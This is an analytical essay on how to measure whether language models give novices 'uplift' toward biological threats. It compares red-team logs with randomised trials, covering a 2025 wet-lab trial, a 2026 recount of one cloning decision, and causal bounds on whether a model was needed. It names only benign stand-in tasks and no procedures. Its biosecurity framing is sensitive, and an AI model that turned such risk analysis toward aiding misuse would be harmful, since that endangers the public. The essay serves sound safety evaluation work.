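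The agreement between scores and logs is also weaker evidence than it seems because both methods would tend to miss modest help. The scores could detect only differences of about a point or more. Staff reading long chats without a rule would probably notice a striking answer that solved a hard problem, but they could easily miss an ordinary reply containing the technical term that led a team to the right paper. The logs are therefore good evidence against dramatic help from these models, but much weaker evidence against a small benefit.

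*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models on chemical and biological threats, says small uplift studies can be valuable if evaluators don't overstate them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* goes further, advising researchers to abandon formal hypothesis tests in uplift studies and combine numbers with qualitative description of how AI changes what people do. Under that approach, RAND's most useful finding is that LLM A's users gave up on it, rather than the 0.64 result.

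RAND published every team's biology and operations scores, so an outsider can spot the copying error and recompute the averages. It could have published a table of similar size from the logs, listing for each team with a model the number of refusals, the number of replies the team checked elsewhere, and the number of critical steps whose content appeared in a reply before it appeared in the plan. Those counts would reveal nothing hazardous, and a second reader could have reproduced them from the same logs.

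## The 2025 laboratory trial and its 2026 reanalysis

Two separate teams have studied the records of a larger experiment, the 2025 laboratory trial of 153 novices. The second team gave a different explanation for why so many novices failed one of the hardest tasks.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. It recruited people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to an arm with the internet and language models and 76 to an arm with the internet alone. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions.

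The tasks followed the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless stand-ins that did not fit together into anything dangerous. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. A pipetting warm-up came before them and a measurement exercise came after. Staff set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a procedure themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

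The models were the newest from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the companies' safety classifiers were off, so refusals are less likely to explain a null result here than they were for RAND's LLM A. In the other arm, firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI-written answers above search results. Four of the 76 people in that arm later admitted using AI at least once, and seven gave no answer. Leaving out the four did not change any conclusion.

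| Task | With models | Internet only | P (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting warm-up | 82% | 78% | 0.33 |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.75 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.19 |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |

The last row shows the main outcome, which four people achieved in one arm and five in the other. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the model arm would finish the core tasks. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

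Outside forecasters had also expected more of the models. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), biosecurity experts and virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast of success was 12% without models and 27% with them. The virologists' median forecasts, 30% and 40%, were the furthest from the results. The overall medians imply that models would multiply success by about 2.25. The trial does not rule out that ratio, because Hong and colleagues' estimate for the core tasks runs from 0.69 to 2.35.

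The cell culture result looks like the best evidence that the models helped, but it deserves some caution. Its P-value of 0.059 comes from a one-sided test of whether the model arm did better, and the usual two-sided test would give a value roughly twice as large. The table also covers five separate tasks, so even if the models had no effect, there would be up to about a one-in-four chance that at least one task would have a P-value of 0.059 or lower.

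Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and the P-value fell to 0.025. But people decided whether to attend after they knew which arm they were in. Those who were failing may have been more likely to stay home in one arm than in the other, which would bias the comparison between regular attenders.

### Ahead at 21 steps out of 22

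Hong and colleagues split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people in each arm completed each one. The model arm was ahead on 21 steps, all but the final step of the cloning task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, reports that the model arm was ahead on 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.

The 22 steps are not independent, because nobody can complete the fourth step of a task without the third. An arm in which more people start a task will therefore tend to be ahead for most of it. This makes a lead at 21 or more steps more likely to arise by luck than it would be with 22 separate coin tosses, where the chance is about 1 in 180,000. How far each participant got is a better measure. Hong and colleagues' regression on that measure gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending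 on the task, that the models helped people get further.

The count also depends on which steps are listed. Before the trial, the researchers registered a halfway mark for each task. For virus production, ten people in each arm reached it, a very slightly lower rate in the model arm (13.0% against 13.2%). The 22-step list uses an easier mark instead, and the model arm leads on that one. Neither mark is wrong, but a reader who sees only "21 of 22" can't tell that the stricter mark would have made it 20.

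### What participants used and what they thought of it

People in the model arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used the models more often than any single website. Yet when the researchers asked which resource had helped most, both arms named YouTube. That is plausible for hands-on work, since a video can show how to hold a flask. But logs may reveal little about technique, because the browser history would show that a participant opened a video, while the participant might never write down in the notebook what they learned from it.

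Heavier use of the models did not reliably predict success. Hong and colleagues could test this only on cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. A participant whose use was one standard deviation higher had 1.39 times the odds of succeeding, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and people who are stuck ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

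Hong and colleagues also report that 40% of participants in the model arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have got them better advice. The count covers only OpenAI's and Google's models because the records of conversations with Claude did not include uploaded files, so some of the 40% may have sent images to Claude.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models had helped them. Participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped, but they were guessing, since they had not tried them.

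### Recounting one step

Some people took the trial's results as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. A better chatbot might help novices if they fail because of wrong advice, but it will not help them much if they fail for lack of practice.

On 6 November 2026, researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND published an analysis that bears on this dispute, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They rebuilt participants' timelines from the study's records and read their chat transcripts, concentrating on one decision in the cloning task. Participants had to work out which of 17 available materials would make two specified products, and by which method. The decision can be made entirely at a keyboard and has a known right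 answer.

The team chose to examine this decision because everything after it depended on it, they expected a model to get it right if it had enough context, and the notebooks made the outcome fairly easy to check. Those reasons are sensible, but they also mean that the team, choosing after the trial's results were public, picked a step where a model's mistakes would be easy to see. Their findings may not hold for the other steps.

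In the original coding, 60 people in the model arm requested materials, 56 of them requested the right ones, and 12 made both products. By that count, 44 people chose the right materials but then failed in the lab, which looks like strong evidence that the lab work required tacit knowledge.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 participants had requested incorrect materials along with the correct ones. The trial's rule for this step was "requested the correct materials", so a participant who asked for the whole inventory would have satisfied it. The team therefore checked the notebooks to see what each participant had actually used in their last attempt.

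| Model arm, 77 people | Original coding | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | not coded | 29 |
| Made both products | 12 | 12 |
| Lost at the choice | 4 | 31 |
| Lost afterwards | 44 | 17 |

The recount attributes most of the failures to work at the computer rather than at the bench. Among people who could have succeeded, 41% did (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) in the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes, and not only a lack of hands-on skill, may have contributed to the trial's low uplift.

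The correction to the coding is convincing. Where a request form and a notebook differ, the notebook is the better record because it shows what somebody did with the materials, not just what they asked for. Hong and colleagues had also hinted at the problem in the trial's own paper, noting that the models often suggested the wrong materials for this task. People with models sent in their first request sooner than people without them, but requested the right materials at about the same rate.

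The trial's paper thanks two of the reanalysis's four authors, one for comments on the manuscript and the other among the SecureBio staff who helped with the study's design and operations. These connections probably explain how the team got the records, and they would matter more if the recount had favored the original coding.

### How far to trust the 41%

The 41% success rate comes from the 29 people who chose the right materials, and they were not a random sample of the arm. Choosing correctly takes care, persistence and some ability to tell good advice from bad, which also help at the bench. The 31 who chose wrongly would probably have done worse than 41% even if they had been given the right answer. Rodriguez and colleagues say nobody can tell whether those people would have failed anyway, and they describe 41% as an upper limit on the rate.

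It isn't a strict upper limit, though. The success rate at the bench for the 60 would be 20% if all 31 would have failed with the right materials, and 72% if all 31 would have succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but the records alone can't rule out any rate in between. Even for the 29, the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 61%.

Automated tests have the same limit. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests how well models plan cloning work, checks each plan in a simulator that reports the first error to block it. According to the paper, this report does not establish whether the later steps would have worked. Similarly, when a novice chooses the wrong materials, the result does not show what would have happened next.

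The last-attempt rule causes a subtler problem, because it can inflate the success rate. Participants could try as often as they liked, and the median number of attempts at this task was two. A participant could use the right materials first, spoil the work at the bench, conclude that the materials must have been wrong, and try others. The recount would class that person as having chosen the wrong materials, although the first failure was at the bench. Nobody who succeeded could be miscounted in this way, because they ended with the right materials. The rule can therefore remove bench failures from the 29 without removing any successes.

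The size of the error depends on how many people switched. If 5 of the 31 had earlier used the right materials and method, the rate would be 12 of 34, or 35%. If 10 had, it would be 31%. The rule can also err in the other direction, because someone who found the right combination only in the final week counts as a failure at the bench despite having had little time to make it work. Coding every attempt in the notebooks, with its date, would settle both cases.

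### Did bad advice cause the bad choices?

The notebooks show that 31 people ended with the wrong materials or method, but not why. To blame a model for one of these choices, a reviewer has to trace the error as Ana's wind step was traced. A model's reply recommending the same wrong combination would be strong evidence, because a bank of 17 materials allows so many combinations that a chance match is unlikely.

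The same notebook entry could also come from a participant who never asked a model about this choice, who rejected a correct reply, or whose question left out information the model needed. In the last case, the reply is wrong partly because of the prompt.

Of the 56 people coded in the recount as requesting the right materials, 33 used them in their last attempt and 23 used something else. Perhaps a model gave those 23 a long list to be safe, or perhaps they asked for extras because they were unsure. A reviewer who traced only the final mistake would miss whatever source had led them to request the right materials.

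#### The other arm

The recounted figures cover only the model arm. A reviewer has to recount the internet-only arm under the same rule to learn whether the models improved or worsened the choice. That is easy in principle, because those participants also kept notebooks and there are no chats to read.

In the internet-only arm, 14 people made both products, so at least 14 must have chosen correctly. If 29 did, as in the model arm, the models made no difference to the choice, and about half of those who chose correctly succeeded at the bench. If 40 did, the models made the choice worse, and their wrong advice did harm. If only 20 did, the models helped with the choice but the people they helped then did badly at the bench, which would make the tacit-knowledge explanation plausible again. The trial's headline result for cloning, 12 successes in the model arm against 14 in the internet-only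 arm, is compatible with all three.

The comparison should also use everyone in each arm as the denominator. In the model arm, 29 of 77 people, or 38%, finished with the right materials and the right method. Comparing that with the same percentage for the 76 people in the other arm would give a fair estimate of how access to the models affected this step, because people were assigned to arms at random. The 41% can't be compared across arms this way, because it depends on who got past the choice, and the models may have changed who did.

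### Newer models and careless prompts

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared models from mid-2025 with models from 2026 on this decision. The accuracy of the advice rose over the period. The older models made several consequential mistakes that the newer ones no longer make, including recommending the wrong materials and the wrong method. They were also much less robust to low-quality prompts. The team expects that a future trial with more advanced models could find more uplift.

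The finding about poor prompts matters more than the gain in accuracy because of how Active Site picked its models. It chose them partly for their high scores on benchmarks that include planning cloning work. *LABBench2* (2026) cites 2025 reports that scores on an earlier set of such questions have passed the human level, although the comparison with humans has caveats. So models of that generation could do well on cloning questions written by experts and still fail to help novices with a cloning choice. Hong and colleagues suspected this. Benchmark questions use technical terms and contain what the model needs, while a novice may not know what to include or which follow-up question to ask. Righetti makes a related point in the METR post, that a trial like this measures the model's ability and the user's skill together.

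A model that copes with a badly written question therefore removes only one of the reasons the novices' results differed from the benchmark's. The user still has to be persuaded by a correct reply, and Zhang and colleagues' novices often scored below the models they were using. *BenchBench-Cloning* acknowledges a gap in the opposite direction. It sends each model a single fixed request, whereas scientists usually go back and forth with a model, which can ask what materials they have.

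As a rough estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had received the right answer and used it, and 41% had succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have made both products. That is 32% of the model arm, compared with 18% of the arm without models. In the actual trial, 4 of the 12 people who succeeded at cloning also finished the other two core tasks. At that rate, about 8 of the 25 would have completed all three, or 11% of the model arm, compared with 6.6% of the arm without models.

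That would have reversed the order of the two arms on the main outcome, though a trial of this size would still have failed to detect the difference more than three-quarters of the time. The estimate could be too high, because it assumes that everyone takes the advice and that the 31 are as good at the bench as the 29. It could also be too low, because it assumes that a better model would not help with the other core tasks or help the 17 people who never got as far as requesting materials.

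In a second survey, after the forecasters had learned the trial's results, Parry and colleagues asked them what a repeat with newer models would find. Their median for the model arm was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They had also lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They gave these answers before anyone had recounted the notebooks, when 44 of 56 people appeared to have chosen correctly and then failed at the hands-on work. A forecaster who had seen the recount would have had less reason to expect such slow progress, because advice about which materials to use improves as the models do.

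Only another trial can test that expectation. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, and notes that giving participants one more model is straightforward once a team has recruited them. A repeat could also collect the evidence that Rodriguez and colleagues had to reconstruct. Before each attempt, participants in both arms could write one line stating which materials they were about to use, by what method, and where they got the idea. Each note would take about a minute and would record when every choice was made, including those later abandoned. Researchers could then check the sources participants named against their chats.

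## Why step credits and comparisons between arms disagree

Suppose a study reports that a model supplied three out of every five critical steps in the plans of the teams that had it, but that those teams did no better than teams with only the internet. Both results can be correct. Step credits show where the teams with the model got their content, while uplift also depends on how the internet-only teams did, and those teams have their own ways of finding the same content.

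### Credits without uplift

Step credits and comparisons between arms probably disagree most often because of substitution, where the model supplies a step that people would otherwise have found by searching. Suppose 90 out of 100 novices with Model A end up with a workable growing mix for the roof garden, all copied from the model's replies, and 70 out of 100 novices with only a search engine also find one. The model then gets credit for 90 mixes, but access to it added only 20. Something like this happened in the 2025 laboratory trial, where Hong and colleagues report that participants with models made fewer internet searches than those without.

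Step credits and comparisons between arms disagree more when the comparison arm has better tools. One researcher warned Paskov and colleagues of a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose four successive models each raise the success rate by five percentage points, taking it from 10% to 30%, and each trial compares the new model with the previous one. A trial would need nearly 700 people in each arm, or more, to detect a five-point rise reliably, so all four trials might show no significant uplift even though the success rate tripled.

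A bottleneck has the same effect. Suppose a task has three steps, and novices with only the internet complete them 50%, 50% and 10% of the time. A model raises the first rate from 50% to 90% and doesn't change the others. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the whole task is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5% without the model

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.5% with the model

The logs would contain a lot of good advice on the first step, and graders would be right to credit the model with it. A trial would need about 20 people in each arm to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the model's effect on that step, but about 1,320 in each arm to detect the rise in overall success from 2.5% to 4.5%. In a trial the size of Active Site's, with about 77 people in each arm, the model arm would have no more successes than the other arm roughly one time in three, even though the model had nearly doubled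 the true success rate.

Active Site gives a similar explanation for its null result. The chance of finishing all three core tasks depends on the chance of finishing each one, and so few participants finished all three that one or two lucky ones could change the result of the comparison.

The small gap can also grow later even if the first step doesn't change. If a newer model or a better tool raised everyone's success rate on the last step from 10% to 30%, the two overall success rates would become 7.5% and 13.5%, and the same help with the first step would add six percentage points instead of two.

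The third reason is that a list of credits leaves out the time a model wastes and the mistakes it causes. Suppose Model B's advice about the drip line saved Ben 20 minutes of searching, but he spent 35 minutes rewording questions that it refused to answer and checking earlier replies that turned out to be wrong. The list credits Model B with the watering step, but the team has lost 15 minutes overall. RAND suspected that its LLM B slowed teams down in this way, and in the recoded cloning task, the models' wrong advice may have made some novices fail the whole task. Such losses can even make the uplift negative. Reviewers can record the minutes each participant spent on refusals, on advice they rejected and on attempts that followed wrong advice, and report the total next to the credits.

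### Uplift without credits

Step credits can also understate help that a comparison between arms could detect, because a model can help without supplying a step. A participant might describe four ideas to a chatbot and drop the three it criticises. The remaining idea is the participant's own, so the model gets no credit for the step, although it saved the participant from three dead ends. Someone who would have given up may also keep going because a chatbot said the plan looked sound.

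The cell culture task in the laboratory trial may be an example. Participants with models succeeded about six days sooner on average than those without, and made a median of three attempts instead of four. The models probably helped partly by preventing mistakes, and a log has no entry for a failed attempt that never happened. Participants with models were also more likely to start tasks, and starting a task isn't a step that a model can supply.

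Some of this help may come from what people expect of a model, regardless of what its replies contain. Researchers can't easily remove this expectancy effect, because participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues say that researchers must decide whether to treat it as a distortion or as part of how people really use AI. Treating it as part of real use makes more sense when estimating risk, since a real attacker would have the same expectations. When deciding which answers to block, however, a boost in confidence is a nuisance, because almost any encouraging reply might have produced it.

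Researchers can recover some unlogged help by asking a question that debriefs usually omit: "What did you decide not to do, and why?"

### Differences between people

People differ so much that the gap can be positive or negative. At the end of the laboratory trial, 127 participants took a test of non-verbal reasoning. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.91 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture (interval 1.24 to 2.94), and access to the models with about 1.8 times the odds. A participant one standard deviation above average therefore had about 3.6 times the odds of one who was one standard deviation below, roughly twice the odds ratio for access.

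The same people also tended to succeed at several tasks. People had to succeed at cell culture before they could start producing the virus, so finishing the core sequence meant succeeding at both cloning and virus production. Four people in the model arm and five in the other finished it, whereas about two in each arm would have if success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production.

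Random assignment evens out differences in ability in a large trial, but in a small one, chance can put more of the more able people in one arm, which makes uplift look larger or smaller than it is. RAND's black team, which had a model and produced the best of the 15 plans, shows how much one unusual team can matter.

Differences between participants tend to inflate the credit that a model gets from the logs. Capable participants ask better questions, get better answers and complete more steps, so many of the steps that graders credit to a model will be in the plans of people who would have done well without it.

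### How many successes needed the model

A trial can't show which successful participants needed the model, but it can limit how many did. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity. For a red-team study, it is the probability that a participant who had access and succeeded would have failed without access. Write p1 for the success rate with access and p0 for the rate without it. In a randomised trial where p1 is the higher of the two, the probability of necessity (PN) is within these limits, with the upper one capped at 100%:

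(p1 − p0) / p1 ≤ PN ≤ (1 − p0) / p1

In the cell culture task, p1 was 68.8% and p0 was 55.3%, so the limits are 20% and 65%.

Of 100 novices given the models, about 69 succeed. Because the models were assigned at random, about 55 of the same 100 would have succeeded without them. The share of successes that needed the models is smallest if all 55 are among the 69, which leaves 14 out of 69, or 20%. It is largest if all 45 who would have failed without the models are among the 69, which makes it 45 out of 69, or 65%.

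The upper limit is hard to believe. For all 45 to be among the 69, the models must also have caused 31 novices to fail who would have succeeded alone. If the models caused only 5 in 100 to fail in this way, the probability of necessity would be about 27%. If they caused nobody to fail, it would equal the lower limit. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and it is too strong for a chatbot that sometimes gives wrong advice.

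Now suppose graders read the logs and conclude that 80% of the cell culture successes would have been impossible without the models. About 55 of every 100 novices would then have to fail without access, but only 45 in 100 failed in the internet-only arm, so the graders would contradict the trial's point estimates. This check applies only to claims that the models were needed, so graders could credit the models with supplying content in every success without contradicting the trial.

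Graders can also give the models too little credit. If they found that the models had contributed nothing to 95% of the successes, that would conflict with the lower limit of 20%. Either the models would have helped in ways that the logs missed, or the gap between the arms would be due to chance.

#### Sampling error

The limits of 20% and 65% don't account for sampling error, and each success rate comes from fewer than 80 people. Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.97 to 1.62. The lower limit on the probability of necessity equals 1 − 1/ratio, so it could be anywhere from 0 to 38%. An approximate calculation puts the upper limit between 49% and 87%. The graders' 80% is too high on the trial's best estimates, but the trial is too small to rule it out. A trial with about twice as many people and the same success rates could rule it out.

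For rare successes, the check is almost useless:

| Task in the laboratory trial | With models | Internet only | Share of successes that needed the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting warm-up | 82% | 78% | 5% to 27% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 20% to 65% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 35% to 100% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0% to 100% |

These limits also don't account for sampling error. The upper limit is below 100% only when the two success rates add up to more than 100%, so a trial can't rule out even very high claims of credit on a task that most people fail. The tasks that matter most for misuse are usually that hard.

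#### Reading the limits correctly

Even when the ratio between the arms is low, the model may be more likely than not to have made the difference in a given success. American courts have often held a defendant responsible for an illness only if exposure more than doubled the risk, because the probability that the exposure caused it is then above one half. Tian and Pearl point out that this rule is conservative, because the probability can also be above one half at smaller ratios. In the cell culture task, where the ratio was only 1.25, the probability that the model made the difference could be as high as 65%.

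The probability of necessity also leaves out everyone who failed. In the bottleneck example, at least 44% of the people who finish with the model needed it, but only 4.5% finish. A developer estimating risk may care more about the probability of sufficiency, Tian and Pearl's term for the chance that someone who failed without access would have succeeded with it. For cell culture, that chance is at least 30%.

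### Why favourable steps never add up to proof

Evidence about the steps between advice and outcome narrows these limits less than one would expect, as *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) shows. A log can show that the model gave correct advice, the participant followed it, every later step worked and the task succeeded, and still leave it uncertain whether the model made the difference.

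In their example, a medicine raises the share of children in good health from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy. Based on the trial's figures alone, the probability that the medicine caused her good health is between 50% and 100%. Suppose researchers also know how the medicine works at every intermediate step, and Ann's results are favourable at each one. Even with an unlimited number of equally strong steps, the lower limit rises only to 58%.

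The reason is that each favourable result could have happened anyway. Ann's fever fell after she took the medicine, but fevers also fall without medicine, so the fall doesn't show what would have happened if she hadn't taken it. Dawid and colleagues prove that the probability for the whole chain is the product of the probabilities for its links. With one intermediate step, Ann's two links are each at least 73.2% certain, so the whole chain is at least about 54% certain (0.732 × 0.732). Cutting the chain into smaller links makes each link more certain, but there are more of them to multiply, and some doubt always remains.

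For the cell culture task, their formulas would narrow the range for the probability of necessity from 20–65% to 28–57% if the help had passed through an endless chain of equally strong steps and a successful participant's log were favourable at every one.

Unequal steps can give a higher lower limit on the probability of necessity. The limit is highest when the model is the only way to get something that guarantees success. Then the only people who didn't need the model are those who would have succeeded without it, so the probability of necessity is 1 − p0, which is two thirds for Ann and 45% for cell culture. Even a complete record of intermediate steps can't raise the lower limit above that.

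As noted earlier, a plan that names a product the model invented is nearly conclusive evidence that the model supplied the step, but not that the team needed the model. Dawid and colleagues conclude that evidence from intermediate steps cannot be a smoking gun for that need. It can be a hoop test, though. If all of the model's help had to pass through one reply and the log shows that nobody opened it, the probability that the model caused the success falls to zero. Logs are therefore better at ruling out that a model caused a success than at proving that it did.

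#### Which evidence narrows the range

Dawid and colleagues also show where to look for further evidence. In a row of 121 dominoes, suppose each fall raises the chance that the next domino falls from 0.5% to 99.5%. If the first was knocked over and the last fell, the probability that the first brought down the last is at least 46.1%. Finding that the second domino fell raises this only to 46.3%, because its fall was already expected. Finding that the middle one fell raises it to 50.1%. A reviewer with time for one more check should likewise skip near-certainties, such as whether a participant read a reply they had just asked for, and check a step in the middle of the chain that could easily have gone the other way.

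Knowing what kind of person succeeded is often more useful than knowing what happened during the attempt. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower limits from participants' measured characteristics. Suppose half the novices in a trial have some laboratory experience and succeed 90% of the time with or without the model, while the other half go from 21% to 48% with it. The overall rates are 55.5% and 69%, almost the same as in the cell culture task. But at most 11% of the successes in the experienced half needed the model, compared with at least 56% in the other half. Accounting for experience lowers the upper limit for the whole group from 64% to 42%.

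Characteristics can even show for certain that a participant needed the model, which steps cannot. If nobody of a certain background ever succeeds without the model, then anyone of that background who succeeds with it needed it. A trial would need many people of that background to establish that none of them succeeds without the model. Still, a short questionnaire before the session takes little effort, and so does a reasoning test, which Hong and colleagues' results suggest would be useful. In a related approach, *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses what researchers know about how the causes are connected to rule out some of the possibilities that Tian and Pearl's limits allow.

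All the results about Ann assume that the medicine works only through the steps known to the researchers. In a red-team study, confidence, dropped ideas and corridor conversations break that assumption. Murtas, Dawid and Musio consider this case in *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017). When some of the effect bypasses the known steps, the upper limit may be higher or lower than the one from the trial alone, so they advise calculating both and using the smaller.

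### What logs can correct in a trial

A comparison between arms assumes that people used the tools assigned to their arm, and logs show whether they did. If members of the internet-only arm used a chatbot, the measured uplift will usually be too small. If members of the model arm never opened the model, the trial is partly comparing people who all used only the internet. In the laboratory trial, two of the 77 people in the model arm withdrew within 48 hours without using the models.

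Logs can also show that the tools failed. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a review of 6,390 transcripts of AI agents taking safety tests, which found refusals and faulty tool use. These agents worked without people, but the finding also matters for red teams that use AI, because a low score means something different if the model refused the task or couldn't run its tools.

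The models participants could use also changed during the laboratory trial. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the last week. The trial's result is an average over this changing mix, and the logs are the only way to find out who used which model and when.

### Arms first or logs first

The best argument for trusting a comparison between arms is that it doesn't require a theory of how a model helps. Teams get access to the model at random, so the difference in success between the arms includes every effect of access, such as substitution, wasted time, confidence and unrecorded conversations. Nobody has to judge what a team would have done without the model, because teams in the other arm work without it.

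Experts are bad at judging what a team could have done without a model. When Hong and colleagues planned the laboratory trial, they assumed in their simulations that 58.5% of the internet-only arm and 85.5% of the model arm would succeed at cloning. The actual figures were 18% and 16%. A grader who reads a log and writes "this team could not have done it without the model" is making the same kind of guess, but already knows that the team succeeded. In his post for METR, Righetti writes that randomised trials may be "first among equals" as evidence, and he credits this one with establishing how well novices do without AI, which people had disagreed about.

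Forecasters can also use trial results directly to estimate risk. They told Parry and colleagues that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would about double. Their forecasts moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers. There is no comparable way to turn a step credit, such as "the model supplied 11 of 18 steps", into a risk estimate.

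The case for trusting the logs first begins with hard tasks, where few people succeed. On these tasks, a trial of realistic size will probably find no significant difference whether the model helps a little or a lot, so a null result is weak evidence of how much it helps. A log can show that the model gave a correct answer on a step that defeats most people, and one confirmed case proves that it can. Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour rather than average effects. Safety teams worry about the unusual person, and an average over 77 novices may be a poor guide to that person.

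Trials also go out of date faster than the decisions that rely on them. Righetti counted four new frontier models released while the trial was running. He warns that a trial might underestimate what a model can do in the world, because participants may be slow to learn to use it and outside developers may take months to build tools around it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that studies often mix up how well people use AI now with how well they would use it after a few more years of practice. Logs help with estimating what practice would add, since they contain the good advice that today's users ignored. Safeguards take months to build, so a developer that waits for a significant difference between arms will start too late.

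A comparison between arms is better evidence of how much access to a model changes outcomes, provided the trial is large enough. Graders' opinions shouldn't overrule a well-run comparison, because experts' guesses about what novices would do without a model have been too far wrong. When the trial is too small or almost nobody succeeds, the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of access. A developer should then act on what the logs show the model supplied, but treat claims that the model was necessary as provisional.

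| Decision | Record to rely on | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| How much does access raise success on average? | The comparison between arms, with its interval | Read the logs for people who broke the rules of their arm or never used the model |
| Which answers should a safeguard block? | Step credits, with the exact replies behind them | Test whether people can easily find the same content elsewhere, then run the task again with the safeguard on |
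| Why did the trial find no uplift? | The logs of both arms, for refusals, tool faults, wrong advice and steps that everyone found by searching | Compare how many people in each arm completed each step, and calculate how large an effect the trial could have detected |
| What should the next study test? | Step completion in both arms, to find where most people fail | Use the logs to see whether bad advice or lack of skill explains the failures, then run a small trial of that step alone |
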